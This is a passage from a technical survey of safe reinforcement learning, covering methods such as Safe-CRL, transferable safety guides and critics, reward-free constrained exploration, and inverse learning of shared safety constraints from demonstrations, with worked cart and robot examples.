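Z is the probability of surviving for H steps, which Li, Duan and colleagues call the survival mass. The other factor, p, is the probability of being at g after H steps given that the robot has survived. (If goals are continuous, Q_g and p are probability densities.) Ordinary contrastive learning draws its positive examples only from states before the failure and scales their probabilities to add up to 1, so it estimates something like p and leaves out Z.

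For a single run that lasts L steps before failure, the survival mass is 1 − γ^L. Suppose a walking robot can lunge at its goal, stand there from step 6 to step 10 and then fall, or it can walk carefully, arrive at step 101 and stay for good. With γ = 0.99, the two futures compare as follows:

| | Lunge | Careful walk |
|---|---|---|
| Survival mass Z | 0.096 | 1 |
| Share of the surviving future at the goal, p | 0.49 | 0.37 |
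| True value, Z · p | 0.047 | 0.37 |

Ordinary contrastive learning ranks the lunge above the alternative, 0.49 to 0.37, although the lunge's true value is about an eighth of the alternative's. Early in training, almost every recorded run is short and ends in a fall, so the policy can learn from its own near-failures and repeat them.

Safe-CRL makes two changes. First, it weights each recorded example in the critic's training by its survival mass. If an action led to each of the two futures above with equal probability, a simple average would give a share at the goal of 0.43. The correct share is 0.38, because the short run contributes much less surviving time. Second, it adds log Z to the score that the policy maximizes. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so log Z + log p ranks actions in the same order as the true value, and in the theory the added term has a weight of exactly 1. Safe-CRL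 trains a small network to estimate Z by drawing a random H for each recorded state and action and checking whether the run lasted longer than H.

Li, Duan and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated tasks. Two involved driving among obstacles, and the other ten used a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid, often in mazes or among pits. To make falls more common, the researchers made the floor slippery for the walking robots and weakened the humanoid's joints. Each episode lasted up to 1,000 steps. The table gives averages over five training runs, first for the baseline and then for Safe-CRL.

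| Task | Steps at goal | Steps survived | Goals reached at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, open ground | 277 → 684 | 422 → 911 | 87% → 81% |
| Ant, big maze | 122 → 371 | 300 → 768 | 62% → 52% |
| Ant, big pit course | 117 → 452 | 295 → 821 | 73% → 63% |
| Humanoid, open ground | 22 → 266 | 146 → 386 | 61% → 79% |
| Humanoid, big pit course | 8 → 474 | 112 → 647 | 31% → 67% |

Average survival and average time at the goal rose in all 12 tasks, though the gain in time at the goal was modest in three of them. The share of goals reached rose in seven tasks and fell in the other five, all of which used the ant. The humanoid had been falling so early that it rarely reached a goal, so learning to stay upright also helped it reach more of them. The ant could often reach a goal by rushing and then fall, so learning to survive made it miss some of those goals. Even with the correction, the humanoid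 on open ground lasted only 386 steps on average, so the method does not guarantee safety. It also has to learn from failures, with no filter to prevent them.

In an ablation with smaller networks, the log Z term accounted for most of the improvement. On open ground, the humanoid survived for 114 steps with neither change, 146 with only the weighting, 397 with only log Z and 413 with both. Time at the goal followed the same pattern. Raising the weight of log Z above 1 generally made the robots survive longer, but the effect on reaching goals differed between tasks.

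### A term without a goal that still depends on goals

The network for Z learns from recorded runs in which the robot was pursuing particular goals, so it may not be a goal-free safety critic that could serve any new goal, even though its only inputs are the state and the action. Li, Duan and colleagues state in an appendix that their theory uses the average behaviour over the goals in those runs.

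After coasting at (4, 2), the half-trained cart policy from the beginning of this section always survives if the goal is cell 7 and always falls if the goal is cell 9. If nine out of ten practice runs aim for cell 7, a critic without a goal input assigns that action a 10% risk of failure. If a user then always asks for cell 9, the policy falls every time. If practice had been mostly for cell 9, the same critic would have assigned a high risk to the action even when the goal is cell 7, where it is harmless.

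The frozen safety policy on the cart-pole does not have this problem. Its critics also have no goal input, but they predict the results of a policy that has no goal, so their estimates stay the same when the mixture of goals changes. Omitting the goal from a critic's inputs therefore makes it independent of the goals only if the policy it evaluates is also independent of them (premise 3).

Safe-CRL also uses Z only to shape the policy during training, so nothing checks the finished policy's actions when a user gives it an unfamiliar goal. Li, Duan and colleagues did not test whether their survival estimate could protect a different policy.

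### Goals lost to caution

Pecqueux-Guézenec and colleagues mapped the cart-pole's success rate for each combination of starting position and goal. It was lowest near the ends of the track, where the safety policy tended to keep the cart from its goal. The track runs from −2.4 to 2.4 metres, and the furthest goals are at ±2.16 metres. The constraint function there is 2 × 2.16/4.8 − 1 = −0.1, which is exactly where the switch's safety margin begins. So if the critic predicts that the cart will run even slightly past the furthest goal, the safety policy takes over, although 24 centimetres of track remain.

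According to the optimality theorem for perfect filters, protection should cost the agent only those goals that no safe policy can reach. The unprotected learner reached 98% of the goals, so most of the missing ones were probably lost to an imperfect filter. (Some of its successes may not have been safe ones, since the reward required the cart only to come within 5 centimetres of the goal and not to stop there.)

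The 70% average success rate doesn't show this pattern because it applies to goals spread evenly along the track. It would be much lower if most goals were near the ends. A count of mistakes is even less informative by itself, because the settings that prevented every mistake also kept the cart from reaching most of its goals.

A learned safety constraint can also become steadily more restrictive. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (Quessy, Richardson and East, 2025), an agent learns from recorded demonstrations which region it may explore, and keeps updating that region as it trains. With too few demonstrations, it often fails to reach the goal, and each failure shrinks the permitted region. On a simple task of steering around a block, agents with fewer than 125 demonstrations never earned any reward, and after 50 updates one agent classified every move as unsafe and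 stayed where it started.

Quessy and colleagues solve this by deleting the most recent 25 runs from memory when results have been poor, so that the successful demonstrations keep their influence. The agent could then learn the task from as few as 25 demonstrations. However, the deleted runs may include accidents, so the agent regains confidence partly by discarding evidence of them.

An agent can also fail to reach a goal for reasons other than caution. Safe-CRL's success rates differed even between similarly placed goals. On one pit course, the humanoid reached goals behind it to the right more often than goals behind it to the left, because it had explored the right side more. More practice would help with this problem, but loosening the safety filter would not.

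A goal in a safe place may still be unreachable. In *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026) use a high-level policy to set intermediate goals for a low-level one. At first, they judged each intermediate goal only by the probability that the place itself was safe, and the high-level policy sometimes chose safe places behind an obstacle, which the low-level policy could not reach. They had to add a critic that estimates the cost of the rest of the run from the state, the intermediate goal and the final goal.

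### Separate or joint learning

No experiment has compared these designs on the same tasks, and the existing results can't be used to rank them because each study measured something different. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues counted mistakes during training, Cao and colleagues measured the cost of trained policies, and Li, Duan and colleagues measured how long robots survived. A choice between the designs therefore has to be based on how they work.

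Training safety separately makes most sense when accidents during goal learning would do serious harm and a good simulator is available. The frozen safety component protects the agent even when its goal policy is random, and its estimates stay valid when the goals change. But if a goal requires the agent to enter a region where those estimates are poor, the component cannot improve them, so it either lets the agent fail there or keeps it out.

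Joint learning, by contrast, trains the safety estimate on the states that the goals lead to, and the policy learns to approach the goals safely. For a robot that falls within 150 steps whatever it tries, this may be the only way to reach any goals. The drawbacks are accidents during training and a safety estimate that may be wrong for a different mixture of goals.

Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, continuing to train the safety policy while the goal policy explores, but they have not yet tested this. The goal policy's runs would supply new states and actions, and the critic could still estimate what happens if the safety policy takes over from there. The new data would help with premise 4, and the estimate could remain independent of the goals, as premise 3 requires. However, a safety policy that keeps changing could get worse where it was once reliable, so this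 approach would give up the assurance of freezing a policy already shown to work.

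## Safety learned before the task is known

The designers of the cart-pole's frozen safety policy trained it before the agent learned to reach any goal, but they knew the task would be to reach positions along the track. Several other methods learn about danger while the reward is completely unknown. They carry over different things to the eventual task: a model of the dynamics, a policy, a correction to the agent's actions or a prediction of future costs.

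### Learning the dynamics once

A model of the dynamics is the most general knowledge an agent can carry over to a new task. An agent that knows the probability of every next state can compute the best policy for any reward, and the largest safe set for any failure set, without acting in the world again. In reward-free exploration, the agent collects data by seeking out states and actions it has rarely tried, then uses the model to plan once it receives a reward.

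*A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Miryoosefi and Jin, 2021) extends this approach to constraints. Each step yields d numbers instead of a single reward. For the cart, one number could record stopping at cell 4, another stopping at cell 9, and a third falling off. A constraint limits the expected totals of these numbers over an episode. Any weighting of the d numbers gives an ordinary reward, which a standard planner can maximize with the learned model. The algorithm plans a policy for one weighting, runs it for a single episode to measure the totals, shifts the weights towards the constraints that the totals violated, and repeats. To maximize a reward as well, it adds a constraint that the reward reach a certain level and searches for the highest level it can meet. Each run of the final policy follows one of the planned policies, chosen at random at the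 start.

Suppose there are S states, A actions and H steps per episode. To come within ε of the best achievable result, with high probability, the agent needs at most about

min{d, S} · H⁴ · S · A / ε²

episodes. This leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, and a term that matters less when ε is small. The cart has 40 states on the track and three actions. With d = 3, ten steps per episode and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 360 million episodes. Because the cart is deterministic, trying each of its 120 combinations of state and action once would be enough, but the bound has to cover systems where the same action can have many different results. How the bound grows is more informative than its size. The factor min{d, S} cannot exceed the number of states, so beyond a certain point, further goals and constraints require almost no additional exploration.

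This satisfies premise 4, the coverage of the training data, because the agent explores every part of the system that could matter for some reward. It still requires premise 2, that the dynamics stay the same, and either a finite number of states or dynamics and rewards that are linear functions of known features. In the linear case, the bound is about m³H⁶/ε² for m features, regardless of the number of states. The constraint is guaranteed only on average over runs and to within ε. If the cart's owner allows no falls and ε is 0.1, the final policy may still lead to falls in 10% of runs.

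Falls can also happen during exploration. Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, note that Miryoosefi and Jin give no safety guarantee for that phase. Their framework, SWEET, starts from a baseline policy whose expected cost per episode is known to be at least κ below a limit τ. As the agent collects data, it updates its model and an upper bound on the model's prediction error for each policy. While the bound for the baseline is large, the agent follows only the baseline. Later it may use any policy whose predicted cost plus error bound is at most τ, and it picks the one about which the model is least certain. Once the remaining uncertainty is small enough, the agent can plan for any reward and also for a new cost and limit. With high probability, exploration and the final policy both stay within their limits,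 without needing a tolerance of ε.

An agent can learn about reckless behaviour this way because the limit applies to expected cost. If the baseline never falls and a reckless policy always does, a limit of 0.1 lets the agent follow the reckless policy in about one run in ten. The proof uses such mixtures of the two policies to show that a model that is accurate for the permitted policies is also accurate for the forbidden ones. But the limit has to be above zero, so the theorem does not apply to a failure set that the agent must never enter.

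The claim in the paper's title also depends on treating the safety margins as constants. For a new reward and a new constraint, SWEET needs at most about

(H S² A / Δ²) · (1/(ε² Δ_min²) + 1/κ²)

episodes, where Δ is the gap between the exploration limit and the lowest achievable cost, and Δ_min is the smallest such gap that any constraint may have. Without constraints, the bound is H S² A / ε². If both gaps are 0.1, the first term alone is 10,000 times larger than that. Exploration is therefore cheap under a generous limit and may be very expensive under a strict one.

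### A guide that protects and teaches

A robot with continuous movements and dozens of sensor readings cannot explore every state, so practical methods transfer something less general than a full model. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) transfer a policy called the guide. The guide learns in a simulator that provides safety costs but no task reward. It also receives a bonus for the distance it covers at each step, because otherwise it could avoid costs by standing still. When the task becomes known, a separate policy, the student, learns to do it. The guide has no input for the goal, so the system removes the goal readings from the student's observations before passing them to the guide.

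In the version that worked best, the student controls the robot at the start of every run. After the first step that incurs a cost, the guide takes over and keeps control until the run ends. The guide also serves as a teacher, because the student's reward becomes

r + β log π_guide(a | s)

where the added term is higher for actions that the guide would be likely to take. The weight β is the same multiplier that penalizes the student's costs. It rises while the student's expected cost is above the limit and falls once the student is safe, so the student imitates the guide mainly when it needs to.

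Yang and colleagues proved that a guide that is safe in the simulator is also safe in the new task if the actions are the same, the new cost limit is at least as high as the old one, and the readings that the guide doesn't receive have no effect on expected costs. These conditions amount to premises 1 and 2. The theorem covers only runs that the guide controls throughout, so it gives no guarantee if the student has used up part of the budget or steered the robot somewhere the guide would never have gone.

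The switch also happens only after a violation. This is acceptable when the budget allows a few violations per run, as in the experiments, but it would be useless for the cart because the guide would take control after the fall.

The tests used three navigation tasks in Safety Gym, with ten training runs each. In the easiest, the goal and a single hazard never moved. In the hardest, the goal, eight hazards and a vase were in new places in every run. The guide had trained without a goal, yet it kept safety costs within the limit throughout the student's training in all three tasks. The only other method that did so relied on an expert already trained on the target task. Policies pretrained on the same reward-free task that then learned on their own were not safe, so starting with a safe policy was not enough. The violation counts exclude the guide's own training.

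When the student collected all the data, it ended up safe but violated the limit early in training. Having the guide collect all the data avoided those early violations, but the student never found a good safe policy, probably because it had no experience of its own actions. A guide trained without the distance bonus, only to act as randomly as possible within the limit, was just as safe but explored less, and its students learned more slowly. After training with the guide that had the bonus, the student could do the task safely by itself.

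### A guide for a heavier or more slippery robot

Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, drop the assumption that the dynamics stay the same. They disturb the guide's actions during training, for example with random noise, so that it learns to handle movements that differ from the actions it selected. They prove that if the guide is safe under all dynamics within some distance δ of the simulator's, it is safe under every variation that the real task may have. The theorem does not give the amount of noise needed for a given δ, and if δ is large, there may be no policy that is safe under all those dynamics.

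To test this, they multiplied the robot's mass and friction by eight values each, from 0.5 to 1.5, which gives 64 combinations. The table shows the guide's cost per run when it acted without a student.

| Obstacles | Cost limit | Guide without noise: average, worst case | Guide with 29% noise: average, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hazard | 5 | 317, 805 | 0.1, 3.2 |
| 5 hazards | 8 | 269, 863 | 18, 96 |
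| 8 hazards, 8 vases | 25 | 89, 537 | 168, 859 |

Noise helped greatly in the simplest setting. It also helped in the next one, though not enough to meet the limit, and did not help in the most crowded one. The table shows how badly a guide can fail when only the robot's mass and friction change. It cannot show which amount of noise is best, because each entry describes a single trained guide.

A guide that is safe by itself may still protect a student poorly. The guide with 29% noise in the one-hazard setting met the limit under all 64 combinations. Yet in the worst combination, a student that used this guide and acted partly at random incurred nearly three times as much cost in its first round of training as a student learning from scratch. Averaged over all combinations, the guided student's cost was 19% lower than without a guide. Zubia and colleagues point out that a policy that does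 nothing is safe everywhere, but a student can't learn anything from it. Premise 5 may also matter, because the guide takes over only after the student has got into trouble and may have little experience of getting out.

Another test used five hazards, 1.5 times the mass and half the friction, which was one of the hardest combinations. The student was almost completely safe from the start of training when its guide had been trained with noise, but not when the guide had been trained without it.

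### Moving a safety component to another task

SQRL, the critic that constrains its own policy, had been transferred only to harder versions of its training task. Three other studies tested a safety component on a task with a different kind of reward. *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* (Grbic and Risi, 2021) transferred a network that corrects the agent's actions. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright, 2020) transferred a cautious policy that other policies learn to resemble. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) transferred a network that predicts how soon the agent will incur a cost.

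| Study | Training task | New task | Role of the component in the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grbic and Risi | drive to a goal | press the right button, or push a box to a goal | adjusts actions as the agent takes them |
| Miret and colleagues | remove or add cells in a still world | the other task, or a world that changes by itself | changes what the task policy learns |
| Mani and colleagues | press the right button | drive to a goal | gives the task policy an extra input |

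All three studies tested the component zero-shot, meaning without training it further on the new task. The task policy still learned the new task in every case.

The instinct network receives the agent's observations and the action a_P that the task policy proposes. It outputs an action of its own, a_I, and a number m between 0 and 1. The agent then executes

m a_P + (1 − m) a_I

so m = 1 leaves the task policy in control and m = 0 hands control to the instinct. Grbic and Risi first trained a policy to reach goals in an empty arena. They then froze it, added 24 hazards in a dense grid, and trained the instinct to prevent collisions. Its reward at each step was

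15 (1 − 100h) m r

where h is 1 in a hazard and 0 elsewhere, and r is the progress towards the goal. The factor m discourages unnecessary interventions.

This reward makes the instinct less independent of the task than its later use suggests. If the robot hits a hazard while moving towards the goal, the reward is strongly negative, as intended. But if it hits one while moving away from the goal, both r and (1 − 100h) are negative, so their product is a large positive reward. A collision should be penalised wherever the goal is, though this flaw may seldom have mattered because the frozen policy usually drove towards the goal.

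The instinct nevertheless worked well with new, randomly initialized policies. The button task had eight hazards in random places, and in the pushing task the robot had to cross a grid of 20 hazards to reach the box. Grbic and Risi trained ten such policies on each task and compared them with policies that learned from scratch and with policies pretrained on the goal task. The policies with the instinct had far fewer collisions than either alternative. On the button task, the median was 608 collisions over a whole training run, or about one per hundred episodes. The final policies earned slightly less reward on the button task and about the same on the pushing task.

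The instinct transferred to both new goals and new policies, which supports premise 3 for a component trained alongside only one policy. Two features of the design may have helped. The instinct receives the proposed action, so it can respond to a policy it has never encountered. The task reward also penalized collisions, so the new policies learned to avoid hazards too. Grbic and Risi did not run the finished policies without the instinct, so it is unclear how much of the safety came from the instinct and how much from the policies.

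### Side effects as the thing to avoid

Miret and colleagues studied side effects, which are unwanted changes that an agent makes to its surroundings. Their test environment, SafeLife, is a grid of living and dead cells that follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. The agent has to remove unwanted cells in one task and create patterns in marked places in the other, and it should disturb nothing else in either. Cells in still worlds change only when the agent interferes, but dynamic worlds also have patterns that change by themselves, so the agent has to distinguish its own effects from these changes.

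Their safe agent learns only to reduce side effects and receives no task reward. The task policy then minimizes

ordinary training loss + β · distance between the two policies

where the distance measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. The safe agent never takes control, so nothing checks the task policy's actions once training is over.

The safe agents trained on one task in still worlds, then helped train policies for the other task without further training. For the dynamic worlds, the researchers chose the less similar training task, so the task and the dynamics changed together. On 100 test levels, the resulting policies generally did about as well as policies trained alongside a new safe agent, except when adding patterns in a dynamic world, where a new safe agent led to faster solutions. When the task was to remove cells in a dynamic world, a policy trained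 with a direct penalty for side effects caused very few of them, but only because it did very little and failed to learn the task.

The comparison is not entirely even, because β was 0.005 for the transferred safe agent, half its value for the safe agents trained from scratch, so the transferred agent had less influence on the task policy. Miret and colleagues also picked the best policy from each run by its speed on the same 100 levels they used to report results, which probably makes all the methods look somewhat better than they are. A policy that touches nothing causes no side effects, so it is hard to tell how much a safe agent has learned about avoiding particular kinds of damage and how much it just favours inaction.

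### Telling the policy how close danger is

The component of Mani and colleagues estimates, for each state, the probability that the agent will next incur a cost in 1 to 4 steps, in 5 to 8 steps, and so on up to 80. It takes no actions itself, but the task policy receives these probabilities as an additional input. The idea is that a policy penalized for early accidents often becomes too cautious everywhere, and that it can explore more freely with information about which states are close to danger.

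The extra input helped when the network learned together with the policy, without any transfer. On the task of driving to a goal, a standard constrained learner earned an average return of 11.6 with the extra input and 6.3 without it. Costs fell only slightly, from 1.61 to 1.49 per hundred steps.

The transfer test compared three networks on a new task: one trained on the button task and then frozen, one trained on the button task and then fine-tuned on the new task, and one trained on the new task from scratch. With a new task policy, the agent learned faster and met the cost limit earlier with the frozen network than with no network, but its final performance was better with the network trained from scratch. With the fine-tuned network, the agent met the limit earlier and its final performance was close to that with the network trained from scratch. When the task policy also came from the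 button task, the agent again did better with fine-tuning than with freezing, learning faster and incurring lower costs.

Part of this gap probably arises because the tasks had different failure sets, contrary to premise 1, rather than because they had different goals. In the button task, pressing the wrong button and hitting a moving obstacle also incur costs, while the driving task has neither buttons nor moving obstacles. To make the transfer work, Mani and colleagues had to merge the robot's separate sensors for each type of object into a single one that reports the nearest object and its type.

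The network's estimates also depend on the policies that produced its training data. It is trained on runs from many recent versions of the task policy, which give wider coverage than the latest version's runs alone and worked better in a comparison on one task. But all those versions were trained to press buttons, so, as with Safe-CRL's survival estimate, the network's warnings may be wrong for an agent with another goal. Because the network only informs the policy, the policy can learn to ignore a wrong warning, which it couldn't do if the network were part of a filter.

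### Re-evaluating old policies

With successor features, an agent carries over predictions about a set of old policies and recombines them when the task changes. The designer describes each step by a vector of features φ, such as "delivered a parcel to the north ward" or "scraped a wall". For each old policy π, the agent learns the expected discounted total of every feature after an action:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ_t + γ φ_{t+1} + γ² φ_{t+2} + …]

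If the reward of a new task is a weighted sum of the features, r = w · φ, then the old policy's value in that task is w · ψ^π(s, a). Its expected cost is v · ψ^π(s, a), where v gives the cost of each feature. The agent can calculate both for any new weights without first acting in the new task. This resembles Miryoosefi and Jin's weighting of d numbers, except that ψ^π describes a particular policy instead of the dynamics.

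For example, suppose a hospital delivery robot has learned three policies, and its predictions from the current state are as follows. In the new task, a delivery to the north ward is worth 10 points and a delivery to the south ward is worth 5.

| Old policy | North deliveries | South deliveries | Scrapes | Value in the new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route north | 0.9 | 0 | 0.20 | 9 |
| Slow route south | 0 | 0.7 | 0.02 | 3.5 |
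| Round trip | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 8.5 |

The fast route has the highest value, but it is too risky if each scrape has a cost of 1 and the limit on expected cost is 0.1. The robot therefore chooses the round trip. If the hospital then installs glass walls and the cost of a scrape triples, the round trip's expected cost rises to 0.24, and only the slow route south stays within the limit. The robot needs no new experience to handle the changes in both reward and cost.

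These predictions are on-policy, so premise 3 matters again. The figure of 0.08 scrapes is correct if the robot completes the round trip, but in practice such an agent usually compares the policies again at every step and may switch. If the predictions are exact and there is no constraint, always taking the action with the highest value earns at least as much reward as following any single old policy. Costs have no such guarantee, because risks that are acceptable individually can add up across switches and exceed the budget. To prevent this, the robot would need to track its remaining budget, as in Sootla and colleagues' method.

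The approach also fails if a new task rewards something the features do not describe, such as driving quietly at night. Because ψ includes the effects of the dynamics, all the predictions become outdated if the robot gets new wheels. Zubia and colleagues list two methods for safe transfer with successor features among those whose guarantees require the safety-relevant dynamics to stay the same.

### Learning to adapt from many tasks

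The safety components described so far each came from a single training task or a few related ones. An agent trained on many tasks can learn how danger varies between them and adjust to a new task from a little experience. MESA (Luo and colleagues, 2021) does this with a safety critic. According to *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), the critic first learns across several environments, then adapts to a new one using a small set of recordings, and finally works with a recovery policy while the agent learns the task. The safety component stays separate from the task policy, but it needs data from the new environment and a weight update before it can protect the agent there.

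Moeini and colleagues developed a method, SCARED, that adapts without changing any weights. Its policy receives the history of its earlier actions, rewards and costs in the new task, including those from previous episodes, and can use them to choose the next action. It also receives the cost budget that remains for the current episode. During pretraining on many tasks, the policy maximizes

Σ G_k − λ Σ max(0, C_k − δ)

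where G_k is the expected return in episode k, C_k is the expected cost and δ is the budget. Only the excess over the budget counts, so a cautious episode cannot make up for a reckless one. The multiplier λ grows according to the worst episode. Under certain assumptions, the paper proves that this procedure can settle only on policies that earn the highest return possible within the budget in every episode. The proof concerns the tasks that the agent trains on and does not guarantee that the budget will hold in unfamiliar ones.

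In one test, the agent moved through a 9-by-9 grid with 25 obstacles and perceived only its own position, so it could locate the obstacles and the goal only by running into them. The obstacles and goals were mostly near the centre in training and mostly near the edges in the tests, so the agent could not succeed by interpolating between familiar layouts. Two similar tests used simulated robots with continuous movements. In two more, Moeini and colleagues gave walking robots target speeds that were absent from training but within the training range.

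In all of these tests, returns rose and costs fell from episode to episode, although the weights stayed fixed. A larger budget led to bolder behaviour and higher returns, and nearly all episodes stayed within the budget. Two earlier methods that updated their weights to adapt to new tasks didn't reduce costs in this way. A third method, trained to imitate the learning histories of safe agents, did fairly well on the grid. On the continuous navigation tasks its returns improved but its costs didn't fall, and with one of the walking robots its costs rose.

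This is zero-shot in that the agent does not train on the new task, but it still learns there. The transfer also differs from that of a fixed safety critic, because the obstacles move between tasks and the agent carries over a way of finding each new failure set. SCARED uses one policy for both the task and safety, so nobody can separate out its knowledge of danger and use it with another policy. According to Moeini and colleagues, however, Kwon and others applied run-time adaptation to a separate shield in 2025 to protect agents in unfamiliar environments.

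An agent can learn from costs in this way only if it can continue after a mistake. In the grid, hitting an obstacle adds one point of cost and the agent carries on, with budgets of between 1 and 10 points per episode. If the first collision destroyed the robot, there would be no later episode in which to avoid another. The agent would therefore need information about what counts as failure before it starts.

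## Inferring a shared constraint from several tasks

People who already avoid a danger can show through their behaviour what counts as failure, even if nobody has written it down. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Inverse constraint learning infers such a rule from safe demonstrations. It assumes that failure means the same thing under every goal (premise 1) and uses several tasks to work out what that failure is.

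### What one task leaves open

Suppose a learner knows how the cart moves and which reward each expert was pursuing, but not where the track ends. An expert sent to cell 3 stops there and never visits cells 4 to 9. These cells may be forbidden, or the expert may have had no reason to go there. If another expert is sent to cell 9 and reaches it, the learner can infer that cell 9 is allowed, but still can't tell whether cell 10 is.

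Experts are most informative when leaving the allowed region would increase their reward. Suppose the reward is higher the further the cart goes before stopping. The expert stops at cell 9, although the cart could have rolled to cell 10 for a higher reward. If the unknown constraint concerns only cells, it must forbid cell 10. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents an algorithm that picks start and goal states for new demonstrations to reduce the remaining uncertainty about the constraint.

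This reasoning fails if the reward is unknown, because the expert may have wanted to stop at cell 9. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations. Most methods therefore assume a known reward and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains what the experts did.

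### Cheaper paths as evidence

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned this reasoning into a search problem. If a demonstration is the cheapest safe way to do its task, any cheaper path that obeys the known dynamics and limits must break the unknown rule. They divide the space into cells and give each cell z a label O(z), which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed. A solver then looks for labels such that

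Σ O(z) = 0 over the cells of each demonstrated path

Σ O(z) ≥ 1 over the cells of each cheaper path

A cell is certainly forbidden if the solver finds no solution in which it is allowed.

A 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped obstacle has 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible forbidden sets before the first demonstration. The table shows how many remain.

| Demonstrations | Sets left, using demonstrated paths only | Sets left, using cheaper paths too |
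|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The last three sets differ in two cells, and no further task could distinguish them, because no better path than the expert's goes through only one of those cells. A long straight wall can also go undetected. If the expert minimizes path length, driving straight along the wall gives no evidence of it, since no path through the wall would be shorter.

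Chou and colleagues also proved that, in general, demonstrations can prove a state forbidden only if it lies within one step of the edge of the forbidden region. The cart moves at most three cells per step, so any run to cell 13 first lands on cell 10, 11 or 12. A rule against those three cells would be enough to explain why the experts avoid cell 13, so no number of tasks can prove that cell 13 is itself forbidden. This doesn't matter while the dynamics stay the same, but a cart with a top speed of 4 could jump from cell 9 straight to cell 13.

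### A game between constraint and policy

A grid becomes impractical for a robot with many joints, so Kim and colleagues represent the constraint as a function c that can be a neural network. Their algorithm alternates between two steps. First, it trains a policy π_k for each of the K tasks to earn as much reward as possible while keeping J(π_k, c), the expected total of c over a run, at or below 0. Then it changes c to increase

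Σ_k [J(π_k, c) − J(π_k^E, c)]

where π_k^E is the expert's policy for task k. The new constraint thus penalizes rewarding behaviour that the experts chose to avoid. If a policy drives the cart past cell 9 to earn more, the next constraint penalizes the cells it entered.

With a single task, this procedure forbids too much. Learning algorithms commonly encourage randomness, so the policy occasionally visits every state it can reach. The procedure can then increase the sum by penalizing every state that the expert did not visit. If the only expert went to cell 3, the constraint also forbids cells 4 to 9, and an agent that obeys it can't reach a new goal at cell 7. With several tasks, penalizing a cell that any expert used also lowers the sum, so the procedure is less likely to forbid that cell.

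Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. It could walk through the walls, but received a one-point penalty for each step inside one. The ten tasks had different goals, each with two starting positions. A constraint learned from one task contained false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and taking their average or maximum did not work either. A single constraint learned from all ten tasks approximately reproduced the maze, and the policies matched the experts' reward and safety after one round of the algorithm.

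However, the learner had demonstrations of all ten tasks, so the experiment did not include a held-out goal. The paper does have a theorem about new goals. If the training tasks and the new ones come from the same distribution and there are enough training tasks, policies trained under the learned constraint are, on average, almost as safe and successful as the experts, though they could still fail repeatedly on a rare goal.

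Recovering the constraint exactly is much harder. Kim and colleagues prove that it is possible with as many distinct optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, provided that the constraint lowers each expert's reward. For the cart, that means at least 120 experts, and those sent to cells 3 and 4 would not count, because the end of the track does not lower their reward. Kim and colleagues call this goal too strong, since an agent needs to know the constraint only where its tasks might lead it.

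### A new reward without the old ones

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) infers constraints without knowing the experts' rewards and tests them on new rewards. For example, a car might have demonstrations of left and right turns but need to drive straight on. The method describes each expert by expected totals of chosen features, such as how much time a car spends close to others. If each safety rule limits a weighted sum of these totals, any random mixture of safe policies is also safe. The method therefore allows a policy only if its totals match those of some mixture of the experts.

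They proved that this is the largest set of policies that can be guaranteed safe based on the demonstrations. In grid worlds and a driving simulation, the learned constraints transferred safely to different tasks and environments.

Kim and colleagues object that the agent can only replay what the experts did, so it may do very badly on a new task. This problem is worse when the features are more detailed. Suppose one expert stops at cell 3 and another at cell 7. If the features count the time spent in each cell, no mixture of the two matches a policy that stops at cell 5, so the method forbids it. If the only feature is distance travelled, stopping at cell 5 falls between the two demonstrations, so the method allows it. Coarse features give the agent more freedom, but the guarantee then holds only if those features can express the real safety rule.

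### Failure or the point of no return

Constraint learning was supposed to recover the failure set. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that it usually recovers a larger set, which contains every state from which failure is unavoidable. (Control engineers call this set the backward reachable tube.)

No safe expert enters (8, 3), where the cart is still on the track but bound to fall. An unrestricted policy does enter it, so an algorithm that compares the experts with that policy marks (8, 3) as forbidden, along with the states beyond the edge.

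More demonstrations can't help distinguish an expert who avoids falling from one who avoids every state that makes a fall unavoidable. The first expert must also avoid those states, since entering one would lead to a fall. The second never falls, because the states it avoids include the failure set. Both therefore have the same safe policies to choose from, and the same best policies for any reward.

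Qadri and colleagues then show which set the learning algorithm picks. The best classifier for telling the two kinds of behaviour apart is

c(s) = log [ρ_policy(s) / ρ_expert(s)]

where ρ is how often each visits state s. If the unrestricted policy visits every state and the experts between them visit every safe one, c is infinite exactly where failure is unavoidable. This is the complement of the largest safe set, which the reachability recursion computes from a known failure set.

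To test this, they trained experts to steer a simulated car around a circular obstacle, using about 200 combinations of start and goal. They used two versions of the car, one with much tighter limits on speed and turning. For both versions, the learned set resembled the set that a reachability solver computed, and the solver's set was larger for the less agile car. They attribute the remaining errors to parts of the state space with few demonstrations.

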